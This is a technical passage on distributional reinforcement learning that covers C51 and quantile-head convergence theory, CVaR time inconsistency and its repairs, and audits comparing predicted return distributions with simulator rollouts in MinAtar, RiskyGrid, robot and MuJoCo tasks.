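The exact version of C51's update is the distributional Bellman operator. It starts from a guess at the return distribution of every state and action, and replaces each guess with the distribution of $r + \gamma G'$, where $G'$ follows the guess at the next state and action. To judge how far a guess is from the truth, one needs a distance between distributions. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions:

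$$W_1(Z, Z') = \int_0^1 \left|F_Z^{-1}(u) - F_{Z'}^{-1}(u)\right| du.$$

Moving a whole distribution up by 3 gives a distance of 3. Moving 5% of the probability down by 4 and leaving the rest alone gives a distance of 0.2.

Each application of the operator shrinks the largest distance between two guesses by at least the factor $\gamma$, a property called contraction. Adding the same reward to both guesses leaves every gap unchanged, multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks every gap, and averaging over next states cannot produce a distance larger than the previous largest one. If one guess is correct, the other must therefore approach it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error at least halves every 69 rounds from any starting point.

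C51 cannot store the exact result, because it has to project each new distribution back onto its bins. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to the argument. Contraction survives in the 1-Wasserstein distance but not, in general, in versions of it that give large gaps extra weight. A more natural measure here is the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative distribution functions:

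$$\ell_2(Z, Z') = \left(\int \big(F_Z(x) - F_{Z'}(x)\big)^2 dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

In this geometry the projection is orthogonal, so it never increases the distance between two distributions. Each projected update therefore multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and repeated updates converge to a unique set of histograms. If the support covers all returns, the squared Cramér distance between these histograms and the true distributions is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is again the bin spacing.

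A finer grid therefore brings the histograms arbitrarily close to the true distributions. At the usual Atari settings of $\Delta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, though, the bound is vacuous. It equals 40, while the squared Cramér distance between two distributions on a range of length 20 cannot exceed 20.

The bound derived earlier for C51's projection spread, $\Delta/(2\sqrt{1-\gamma^2})$, gives a better result. Because the projection errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, it also bounds the root-mean-square gap between the quantiles of the histogram C51 converges to and the true quantiles. At the same settings, that gap is at most 1.4, as long as no probability reaches the ends of the support.

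To account for returns outside the support, Rowland and colleagues add $2q^2\delta$ to the bin spacing in their bound, where $q$ is the probability of such returns and $\delta$ is how far outside the support they reach. A 1% chance of a loss 1,000 below the lowest bin adds 0.2, half the ordinary bin spacing, but makes the 1% CVaR wrong by 1,000. The Cramér distance squares differences in probability, so rare disasters have little effect on it.

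### One transition at a time

A real agent cannot average over all next states, so it builds a target histogram from one observed transition and mixes a small share of it into the old histogram. The 2018 analysis proves that categorical learning from such samples still converges to the same histograms with probability one. The proof assumes a table with a separate histogram for every state and action, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and continued updates to every entry. The result also holds for an agent that improves its policy as it learns, if all targets stay inside the support and exactly one policy is optimal. Because the projection preserves the mean, such an agent still finds the policy with the highest value.

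Deep networks break most of these assumptions. All states share the network's weights, so a correction for one state alters the histograms of others. Training follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of mixing histograms, and Rowland and colleagues left open whether that update converges, even in the tabular case. An agent may also visit some states only a few times.

The condition that only one policy is optimal matters more for distributions than for values. The button that always pays 5 and the coin bet that pays 0 or 10 both average 5, so an agent that maximises value may switch between them after every tiny change in its estimates. For the state one step earlier, each switch barely changes the estimated mean, but the histogram jumps between a single spike and two distant peaks. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots an example in which categorical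 control stays unstable, next to a variant that converges. The variant models only the randomness of the next step, so, like one-step HL-Gauss, it leaves out the risk from later steps.

### How much data a distribution needs

Learning the whole distribution takes essentially no more data than learning the mean. Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove this for a fixed policy and a simulator that supplies $N$ random next states for every state. With rewards between 0 and 1, a 1-Wasserstein error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state requires, up to logarithmic factors,

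$$N \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

This matches the known minimum for estimating values alone. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where returns can range from 0 to 100, an error of 1 requires about a million samples per state. The theorem also requires at least $4/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2) + 1$ bins, or 40,001 here, compared with 51 to 201 in the systems described earlier. That number comes from a worst-case proof. By the root-mean-square bound above, about 700 bins would keep the binning error below 0.5. Extra bins need more computation but no more data.

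A cautious agent is least likely to meet the assumption that samples are evenly supplied. It avoids dangerous states, and a fixed dataset may contain few visits to them, so data are scarce in the states that produce the lower tail.

In their proof, Rowland and colleagues also define a random histogram for each state, which practical agents don't have. It fluctuates around the settled histogram because sampled transitions replace exact averages. Each draw describes chance in the environment, and the variation between draws describes error from limited data.

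### Quantile heads can lose the tail

A quantile head fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns. With $m$ outputs, it estimates the returns at cumulative probabilities $1/(2m)$, $3/(2m)$ and so on, and gives each a weight of $1/m$. It needs no preset support, so it avoids the clipping problem. Its updates also have a fixed point, but that fixed point can be far from the true distribution. It can also have the wrong mean, whereas C51's fixed point has the correct mean if the returns stay within its support.

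Suppose a head has ten quantiles, the lowest at a cumulative probability of 5%, and an episode has ten steps. Each step carries an independent 4% chance of losing 50, and there are no other rewards. At the last step, the loss is too rare to reach the lowest quantile, so the head stores a certain return of 0. One step earlier, the target combines that 0 with another 4% chance of a loss, and the head stores 0 again. The same happens at every earlier step, so the head shows no risk at the start of the episode, even though the chance of at least one loss is 34% and the mean return is −20.

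A head trained on complete returns would capture these losses because, measured from the start of the episode, they are common enough to affect the lower quantiles. Bootstrapping removes them one step at a time. Using more quantiles helps, and with 200, bootstrapping removes only losses rarer than 1 in 400.

In tests on small environments with known return distributions, Rowland and colleagues found that quantile updates were generally more accurate with few points and low discount factors, because quantile points can move to where the returns are. Categorical updates generally did better with more points or higher discount factors.

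### How distribution error reaches the tail

Since CVaR and the 1-Wasserstein distance are both averages over quantiles, one limits the error in the other:

$$\left|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z')\right| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \left|F_Z^{-1}(u) - F_{Z'}^{-1}(u)\right| du \le \frac{W_1(Z, Z')}{\alpha}.$$

With a distance of 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the error in CVaR can be as large as 4. This happens, for example, when an action returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −4 otherwise, and the head predicts the same distribution but with 0 in place of −4. The distance is then 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The value estimate is only slightly too high, at 9.5 instead of 9.3, but the 5% CVaR is 0 instead of −4.

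When an agent compares two actions, the errors in their estimated CVaRs can have opposite signs, so the bound guarantees the right choice only if the true CVaRs differ by more than 8.

Guaranteeing a CVaR error of at most 0.2 would require reducing the distance to 0.01. The required sample grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so this would take 400 times as much data. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all of the error is in the tail. If the error were spread evenly over the quantiles, the CVaR would be off by only 0.2 even without more data. But rare outcomes have the least data, so assuming an even spread would be generous.

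If the root-mean-square gap between quantiles is $d$, the bound is milder, $d/\sqrt{\alpha}$. For a perfectly trained C51 at the Atari settings with no clipping, the error in the 10% CVaR is at most 4.5, which is still large for a support of length 20.

### Exact distributions and a bad plan

Suppose the agent knows every return distribution exactly. The obvious rule is to choose, in each state, the action with the highest CVaR. Training uses the same rule to choose the next action in each target, so the distributions describe the returns of an agent that keeps following that rule.

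Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, give an example with two identical rounds. In each round the agent can either accept a sure loss of 5 or gamble, gaining 100 with probability 0.9 and losing 10 otherwise. There is no discounting, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Plan | Total return | Mean | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble twice | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 178 | 79 |
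| Gamble once | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | 84 | −15 |
| Never gamble | −10 | −10 | −10 |

(The paper misprints the CVaR of 79 as 7.9.) In the second round, the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the certain loss −5, so an agent following the rule takes the certain loss. In the first round, the agent therefore expects to lose 5 later whether or not it gambles now. Gambling now has a CVaR of −15 and refusing has −10, so it refuses in this round too. It ends up with a certain loss of 10, although a plan whose worst tenth of outcomes averages 79 was available.

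The rule goes wrong because it uses the worst tenth of outcomes in round two instead of the worst tenth over the whole episode. If the first gamble fails, which happens 10% of the time, the agent is already in that worst tenth of episodes. All of its remaining outcomes count, so it should compare means, and the gamble's mean is 89. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes the same adjustment in a similar problem, where the correct $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1 after an unlucky step. An agent that keeps $\alpha$ at 0.1 makes a plan at the start and then abandons it, a defect known as time inconsistency.

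One might defend the rule as the solution to a different problem, in which the agent applies caution afresh at every step. That problem has its own definition, called dynamic or nested CVaR:

$$D(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} D(s', a')\right].$$

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that the rule does not solve this problem in general either. In one of their counterexamples, an agent chooses between a certain 0.05 and a risky path that pays 1 unless two mishaps occur in a row, each with a probability of, say, 20%. The risky path pays 0 only 4% of the time, so its 10% CVaR is 0.6, and an agent following the rule takes it. The path's nested CVaR is 0. After one mishap, the 20% chance of a second covers the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so that state is worth 0. At the start, the 20% chance of reaching that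 state also covers the entire worst tenth, so the path is worth 0 there too. An agent that maximised nested CVaR would take the 0.05.

Nested CVaR is consistent over time, but it can make an agent extremely cautious. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a path with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. At each step, the agent considers only the worst tenth of the outcomes left by the previous step, so it ends up treating the unlikely loss as certain.

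CVaR of the whole episode, called static CVaR, has a clearer meaning, since it is the average return of the worst episodes among many. But it can make an agent bolder after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan simulate an agent that walks along a grid above a lava pit. Under static CVaR, the agent keeps heading for its goal even on the row beside the lava, where it would turn back if it had started there. Someone who considers every fall into the lava unacceptable may not want this behaviour. A hard limit on the probability of falling would express that preference better than either kind of CVaR.

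### Repairs

The standard repair for static CVaR, due to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, gives the agent a memory of how the episode has gone. It relies on another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - Z, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $b$, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below $b$, which is an ordinary expectation. It includes the threshold in its state and updates it to $(b - r)/\gamma$ after each reward $r$. The remaining step is to search over starting thresholds.

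In the two-round example, the best starting threshold is 90. After a failed first gamble, the threshold rises to 100. Gambling again then leaves an expected shortfall of 11, compared with 105 for the certain loss of 5, so the agent gambles. After a successful first gamble, the threshold drops to −10, and neither choice can lead to a result below it. CVaR therefore does not distinguish between the gamble, which has a mean of 89, and the certain loss. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) shows that several policies can share the optimal CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected value.

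Lim and Malik add the moving threshold to distributional learning but keep one distribution per state and action. This works if some optimal policy doesn't depend on the history. In that case, they prove that the right distributions are a fixed point under suitable conditions, but they don't prove that learning converges to them from any starting point.

Ávila Pires and colleagues go further and store a separate distribution for every combination of state and "stock", a running total of past rewards. They prove performance bounds for a broad class of objectives that includes static CVaR. They also extended QR-DQN, a standard algorithm with a quantile head, into a deep agent based on these principles and tested it on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong, but the theorems do not cover the neural network.

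Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR to a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels, so a designer can give weight to both the mean return and the worst 5% of returns. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) optimise the static version by alternately finding the best policy for a fixed function that scores total returns and recomputing that function from the policy's return distribution. The objective never falls from one round to the next, but the method guarantees only a lower bound on the best achievable result.

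Another family of methods tracks a changing risk level instead of past rewards. It uses the dual form of CVaR, in which an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. The approach is attractive because risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, and many papers built on it from 2015 onward. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found environments where the approach returns the wrong policy.

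Godbout and Durand (2025) explain the failure in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The calculation splits the opponent's choices into separate problems for each state and risk level, and those problems' solutions cannot always be combined into one opponent for the whole episode. When they can't, the computed value is higher than the policy's true CVaR, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also construct an environment in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level. Gagne and Dayan based their calculation of the static agent's path on the 2015 method, so its exact route past the lava is somewhat doubtful, but the agent's tendency to take more risk after bad luck does not depend on that method.

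By 2026, researchers were trying to make the threshold approach easier to learn. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that the original update gives no reward until the end of the episode. In a task that never ends, each update therefore only multiplies the old estimate by $\gamma$, so any bounded initial estimate shrinks to zero. Their version gives the change in shortfall as a reward at every step. It contracts to the correct answer from any bounded initial estimate, and they derive error bounds for a grid of thresholds. The grid brings back some of the work that the method was meant to avoid, since the agent must learn about every state at many thresholds.

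All of these repairs need more than a standard categorical head provides. C51 learns one histogram for each state and action, calculated as if the agent will maximise the mean from the next step on. The histogram's lower tail therefore describes the risk when the agent's later actions are not cautious.

### Gains without risk aversion

Another branch of theory shows that learning distributions can help an agent that cares only about the mean. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, work with costs instead of rewards and prove "small-loss" bounds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for the difficulty of the environment, the learned policy's excess cost after $n$ episodes is about

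$$\sqrt{\frac{V^*}{n}} + \frac{1}{n} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}},$$

where $V^*$ is the expected cost of the best policy and total costs lie between 0 and 1. If the best policy costs 0.01 on average, 10,000 episodes give about 0.0011 instead of 0.01. The reason is that a cost between 0 and 1 with a small mean must also have a small variance, and fitting distributions by maximum likelihood automatically gives more weight to the less noisy data.

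*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) replaces $V^*$ with the variance of the return, which gives tighter, second-order bounds. If every episode under the relevant policies has a cost of exactly 0.5, the small-loss bound is about 0.007 after 10,000 episodes, while the second-order bound is about 0.0001.

Part of this advantage does not require a distribution. In *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Kallus and Sun obtain small-loss bounds by training a single number with binary cross-entropy. This fits the finding by Farebrother and colleagues that HL-Gauss can outperform C51 without modelling the return distribution.

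The 2023 paper also covers offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and should be cautious about actions that the data barely cover. Its algorithm keeps every candidate set of return distributions that fits the data almost as well as the best one. For each policy, it finds the highest mean cost that any candidate predicts, then picks the policy for which that cost is lowest. The bound grows when the data cover the comparison policy poorly.

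The pessimism comes from the range of candidates, not directly from the width of any one distribution. After a million plays of the coin bet, every remaining candidate has the same two spikes, so the bet incurs almost no penalty despite its wide distribution. The candidates for the lever that the agent has never pulled may all be narrow spikes, but the data cannot rule out those at bad values, and the algorithm assumes the worst of them. The online version in the same paper builds a similar set but picks the candidate with the lowest cost, which makes the agent explore. A network with one categorical head keeps only one candidate, so it provides no range on which to base this pessimism.

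## Experiments that compare learned distributions with simulated outcomes

Prasad restarted simulators from saved states and compared the returns with the predicted distributions to find out what trained networks learn outside the theory's idealised conditions. The audit used 9.6 million replays from 2,450 states to test whether actions really differ in risk as the trained heads predict.

Most of the states come from 33 agents trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Prasad trained five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents on each game. (IQN has a quantile head that can output the return at any cumulative probability, not only at fixed ones.) The games are random because objects appear at random and because sticky actions repeat the agent's previous action with 10% probability.

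### The excess gap between two actions

To find errors that could change a decision, Prasad looked for states where the head predicts a trade-off between the two actions with the highest estimated values. The measure is the excess Wasserstein gap,

$$\Delta_x = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two return distributions, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their means, and $W_1$ again the average gap between their quantiles. If one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, all the gaps point the same way, their average is just the difference in means, and the excess is zero. In that case the better action dominates the other, and any risk measure that prefers higher returns ranks it at least as high. If each action is better at some quantiles, the gaps partly cancel in the means but not in the distance. The excess is then positive, and it equals twice the smaller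 of the two advantages.

A coin bet pays 0 or 10, and a button always pays 7. The button pays 7 more than the bet in the lower half of outcomes and 3 less in the upper half. The distance is the average of these two gaps, which is 5. The means differ by only 2, so the distance exceeds the difference in means by 3. If the button paid 12, it would beat both outcomes of the bet, and this excess would be zero.

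For a cautious agent, this measure includes too many cases. The button that pays 7 has both a higher mean and a higher CVaR than the coin bet, so a cautious agent and one that maximises value would both press it. Only a risk-seeking agent would take the bet. A positive excess is necessary but not sufficient for the mean and the CVaR to disagree.

### Choosing states and testing predictions

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 distinct states from play, ranked them by predicted excess and audited 49 of them. Seven came from the top 0.5% of the ranking, seven from the next 1.5%, and the rest from five lower bands. The top 2% matters most because anyone using the head to find risky situations would look there first. From each audited state, the simulator ran 2,000 rollouts starting with each of the two actions. After that first action, the agent followed its usual greedy policy until the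 game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

A trade-off counted as confirmed only if the excess measured in the rollouts was larger than noise alone would produce. Prasad estimated the noise by splitting the rollouts of a single action into two halves and measuring the excess between them, which would be zero without sampling error. A predicted trade-off counted as refuted only if the predicted excess was above the 97.5th percentile of the measured excess, obtained by resampling the rollouts. A correction for the number of tests limited the expected share of false findings to 10%. Many predictions were neither confirmed nor refuted, usually because the predicted excess was too small to test.

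Two mistakes spoiled earlier versions of the audit, and both could affect any study of this kind. One is that copying a simulator's state usually copies its random number generator too. Every rollout is then identical, so the true return distribution looks like a single spike. Prasad's first audit contained this mistake, which led to the conclusion that all predicted risk was false. The mistake was noticed only because a game with random events was behaving deterministically. Giving each rollout a fresh seed fixes it.

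The other mistake was to ignore the noise floor. The Wasserstein distance adds up absolute gaps, so sampling errors do not cancel, and two samples from the same distribution always seem to differ. In one high-variance Breakout state, two sets of 200 rollouts from the same distribution had an average excess of about 0.07, and the excess was above 0.22 in one case in twenty. The second audit used 200 rollouts and a fixed threshold of 0.05, so it counted two thirds of the predictions as confirmed when all of those results were noise. The noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so going from 200 to 2,000 cuts it to about a third.

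### Predicted trade-offs that the simulator contradicts

| Head | Game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, other states | Correlation of predicted and measured excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
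| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

Prasad did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states audited for these agents. Some false predictions are easy to recognise. In a fifth of QR-DQN's top Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 rollouts gave the same return. The heads still output wide distributions that crossed each other, with an excess of up to 0.44.

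In states where the observation nearly fixes the distribution of outcomes, Prasad refuted about as many of QR-DQN's top predictions, or more, so mixing game states that the agent cannot tell apart does not explain the result.

Further training did not lower the refutation rate either. On Breakout, QR-DQN's rate was already 81% after 500,000 steps and was 83% after 3 million, while its average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents with higher scores did not have lower refutation rates. The false predictions also differed between training runs. When Prasad showed a top state to the other four QR-DQN agents for the same game, they reproduced a median of 3.8% of the predicted excess.

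Prasad attributes the results to what the three algorithms share, which is bootstrapped targets from a changing policy and a neural network that has to generalise, and thinks the output format matters little. But C51's format could produce its results on its own. With bins 0.8 apart and a discount factor of 0.99, the earlier bound on projection spread would allow a standard deviation of up to 2.8 where nothing is random, and the audit could typically detect an excess of 0.07. Two actions can then get histograms of different shapes because their later rewards fall differently on the grid. Repeating the audit with a finer grid would show how much of C51's 81%, 95% and 57% comes from the bins.

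The audit also covered two QR-DQN agents for full-scale Atari games, pretrained on 10 million frames. On Breakout, Prasad refuted all 14 top predictions, which averaged 0.184 against a measured excess of 0.000. On Seaquest, the top predictions averaged 0.021, too small for the test, and only 2 of 14 failed it. The comparison shows that false spread also appears in larger networks, but because both agents had trained without sticky actions, it isn't a second test of how heads respond to chance.

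### False alarms in games with little to miss

The confirmation test uses only the rollouts, so zero confirmations mean that it detected no trade-offs between the top two actions in the audited states, whatever the heads predicted. This is probably because the rollouts differ only in their first action, such as a step left instead of right. The same policy then chooses every later action under the same kinds of chance events, so the two return distributions nearly coincide.

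This weakens several of the study's other results. If the true excess is close to zero everywhere, even a head that would recognise real trade-offs would show a correlation near zero in these games. The refutation rate then mostly measures how many predictions are large enough to test. For example, the full-scale Seaquest agent's predictions were too small to be refuted.

Prasad also compared QR-DQN with a "truth-blind" version, made by shuffling each agent's predicted excesses among its audited states. The rollouts refuted 81% of the shuffled top predictions and 79% of the original ones. Where there are no real trade-offs, shuffling should change very little, because no placement can be better than another. The similar rates are therefore not strong evidence that the heads place their predictions at random.

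The study shows that false alarms are common and that they collect at the top of the ranking because sorting by predicted excess selects the largest errors. A user who inspects the ten riskiest-looking states will therefore see mostly noise. These games can't show how often the heads miss a real risk, which may matter more for an agent that must avoid disasters.

### Choosing the safer action

Prasad also ran a version of the safer-action test on the states in the top 2% where the true 10% CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed. The baseline ignores risk and takes the action with the higher estimated mean. Regret is the average CVaR lost by choosing wrongly.

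| Head | Game | States | Safer action by CVaR | Safer action by mean | Regret by CVaR | Regret by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51 | Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51 | Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

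QR-DQN's tail is a good guide in Breakout but does worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN's tail also helps in Breakout, where it scores 79% against 42% for the mean, but in Asterix it scores 47% against the mean's 73%. Prasad found no rule for predicting which games the tail will help in.

In all three games, choosing by C51's CVaR gave the safer action less often than choosing by its mean, though the samples are small. The CVaR gave the safer action in 21 of 49 states and the mean in 30, and in Breakout the difference was a single state (11 against 12). States from the same agent also share a network and are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. However, regret was two to four and a half times as high with the CVaR in all three games.

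These results are weaker evidence about risk than they seem. If there are hardly any trade-offs, the safer action is usually also the one with the higher true mean, and a rule based on accurate means would nearly always choose it. The regret of 1.36 in Breakout supports this reading. If an action had the higher true mean but was 1.36 worse in 10% CVaR, the excess would be at least 2 × 0.1 × 1.36, or about 0.27, which the audit should normally have detected. The mean-based rule probably failed there because the estimated means were in the wrong order. The test therefore mainly shows whether the head's lower tail or its mean better identifies the action that is better all round, not whether a head can identify when safety is worth a lower average return.

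### Three repairs

Prasad tried to make QR-DQN's tail estimates more accurate by training agents to choose actions according to their 25% CVaR. The agents scored well, but the rollouts refuted 88% to 98% of their top predictions and confirmed none.

Averaging the quantiles of an ensemble of five networks, which should cancel errors that differ between training runs, lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 95% to 57% in Asterix, and from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit of the ensembles also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout. Since confirmation depends only on the rollouts, the ensemble's policy or its ranking must have led to states where real trade-offs exist. The correlation between predicted and measured excess stayed low, between −0.11 and 0.14.

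The remaining repair recalibrated the head with the best increasing function from predicted to measured excess, fitted on some states and tested on others. In the MinAtar games, this function shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, leaving the head predicting almost no trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the spread contains no usable information about true risk. But the choice of games may also explain the result. Their data contain almost no real trade-offs, so the best correction would predict almost none even if the head could detect them elsewhere.

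### A game where the head gets risk right

RiskyGrid, the corridor with a safe reward and a gamble at each step, has the real trade-offs that were missing. The size of the gamble, $g$, varies across the corridor's ten columns and between episodes, and the agent observes the value for every column. Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents for 500,000 steps and ran the same audit.

The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states (97%), and in the other four $g$ was zero, so there was nothing to confirm. This shows that the audit can detect risk. Three other results are evidence that the head had learned it. The predicted excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured one, none of the 42 top predictions failed the refutation test, and choosing actions by the head's CVaR gave the safer one in at least 99% of the states where the actions differed. The head underestimated the size of the trade-offs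 but put them in the right order, which is enough when the means are equal. In a version with much smaller gambles, down to $g = 0.05$, the correlation was still 0.89.

A quantile head trained with bootstrapped targets can therefore learn risk very well, and several features of RiskyGrid may make this easier. The observation shows how large the risk is, and the coin flip comes immediately after the choice at every step. Because the two actions have equal means, the agent should keep trying both and have plenty of data on each.

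RiskyGrid is a particularly easy test because its gamble pays off immediately, which rarely happens in MinAtar or in most situations where caution matters. Even one-step HL-Gauss should rank the sure reward above the gamble. A harder control would put the coin flip ten steps after the choice. Prasad also trained no C51 agents on RiskyGrid, so the study has no positive result for a categorical head.

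### C51 with a frozen policy

Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) compared learned return distributions with simulated outcomes in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a simulated robot task with a drawer, a window and buttons, then froze its policy and trained several kinds of critic to predict that policy's returns. Because the policy was fixed, any prediction error came from the critic. They selected 1,578 state-action pairs, including the ten steps leading up to each change in reward, and ran 200 rollouts from each.

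The experiments measure error with the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square gap between predicted and true quantiles. C51 had the smallest typical error, at 12.2. CODAC, an offline method with a quantile head and built-in pessimism, had 16.4, and IQN had 16.7. FlowIQN, the method the paper introduces, had 18.6. It produces returns by flow matching, which gradually moves random numbers toward the return distribution. Value Flows, an older flow critic, had 54.2.

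The reward in this task changes by 1 when the robot completes a subtask. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, finishing a subtask 13 steps late lowers the return by about 12. C51's error is therefore not tiny, and part of it may be error in the mean, which this distance also measures. The task is deterministic, so all the variation in returns comes from the policy's random choice of actions.

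C51 did badly in an earlier comparison on the same task, in *Value Flows* (2025). Its histogram was noisy, with several peaks, while CODAC's collapsed to a single peak. The paper's own critic had an error three times smaller than the best of the others. Groom and colleagues object that this kind of test doesn't separate the accuracy of a critic from the quality of its policy. Each critic had learned to predict the returns of its own improving policy, but the true returns came from a separate agent. An accurate critic of a poor policy will look wrong if the outcomes come from a good policy. The mismatch could well be large for C51, since its agents succeeded in 4% of attempts on this family of tasks, against 59% for Value Flows.

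C51 also did well in small tests where Groom and colleagues trained critics on repeated samples of true returns. It recovered distributions with two, three and four peaks about as accurately as IQN. In a machine-replacement problem, both C51 and IQN led to the policy with the best 10% CVaR, −18.5, while a flow critic without the new method's correction led to the risk-neutral policy, with a CVaR of −20.1. These results agree with the theory for targets that show the whole return.

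How a method averages its targets also affects the spread of the distribution it learns. A dataset usually contains only one next state for each transition. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state where the return is always 0, and otherwise to one where it is always 10. FlowIQN averages the quantiles of these two targets, so it predicts a return of exactly 5. Groom and colleagues list this loss of spread as a limitation of their method. C51 averages the probabilities instead, which keeps both outcomes.

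Results on Atari are consistent with C51's good performance. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) compares training losses by the error in the estimated return distribution. On Space Invaders with noisy rewards, the loss based on KL divergence gave errors between 1.8 and 2.7 in nine settings, while IQN's errors were between 6.6 and 13.7. Minimising KL divergence to a fixed target is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, which is C51's loss, but a histogram head trained with that loss might have learned a different distribution.

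C51 can have the smallest overall error in one study and still lead to bad decisions in another. The overall error is low when the general level and shape of returns are right, but choosing between two nearly equal actions depends on small differences between their histograms, which can be wrong even if both histograms are roughly right. Another possible explanation is that the policy kept changing while Prasad's agents trained. Auditing action pairs with a frozen policy would show which explanation matters more.

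### Interval coverage in simulated robots

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often returns fall inside predicted intervals. They trained agents to make four simulated bodies run or hop in the physics simulator MuJoCo, then froze each policy and compared its critic's predictions with simulated returns. IQN has a quantile head and the other critics represent a distribution by equally weighted points, called particles, so none of them has a categorical head. Their own method, SVDRL, also learns a smooth description of the distribution and uses it to position the particles.

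The shape error in the table is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true return distributions after subtracting each one's mean, divided by the true standard deviation. The spread ratio is the predicted standard deviation divided by the true one. The last two columns give the share of true returns inside the critic's central 80% interval, before and after subtracting the means.

| Task | Critic | Shape error | Spread ratio | Coverage | Coverage, means removed |
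|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | IQN | 1.05 | 2.01 | 5% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | SVDRL | 0.43 | 1.36 | 1% | 92% |
| Walker2d | IQN | 3.99 | 4.85 | 46% | 100% |
| Walker2d | SVDRL | 0.92 | 1.34 | 2% | 95% |
| Hopper | IQN | 10.36 | 11.18 | 24% | 100% |
| Hopper | SVDRL | 2.25 | 2.95 | 20% | 99% |
| Ant | IQN | 0.73 | 1.24 | 27% | 85% |
| Ant | SVDRL | 0.59 | 0.74 | 3% | 80% |

A critic that predicts no spread has a shape error of exactly 1, because each return differs from the single predicted value by its own deviation from the mean. IQN does better than this baseline only on Ant. On Hopper its error is ten times as large, though this estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 20.6. An agent that relied on IQN's predicted spread on Hopper would overestimate how much returns vary by a factor of eleven.

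The low raw coverage comes instead from biased means. These agents train two critics and build their targets from the lower of the two estimates, to avoid overestimating values. This biases the means, sometimes by many times the true spread of returns. On HalfCheetah, IQN's mean was 74 too low, and only 5% of returns landed in an interval that should have held 80%. With the means removed, the same interval held 97%, because it was too wide. Coverage alone can therefore mislead, since a badly placed interval can be too wide and still miss most outcomes.

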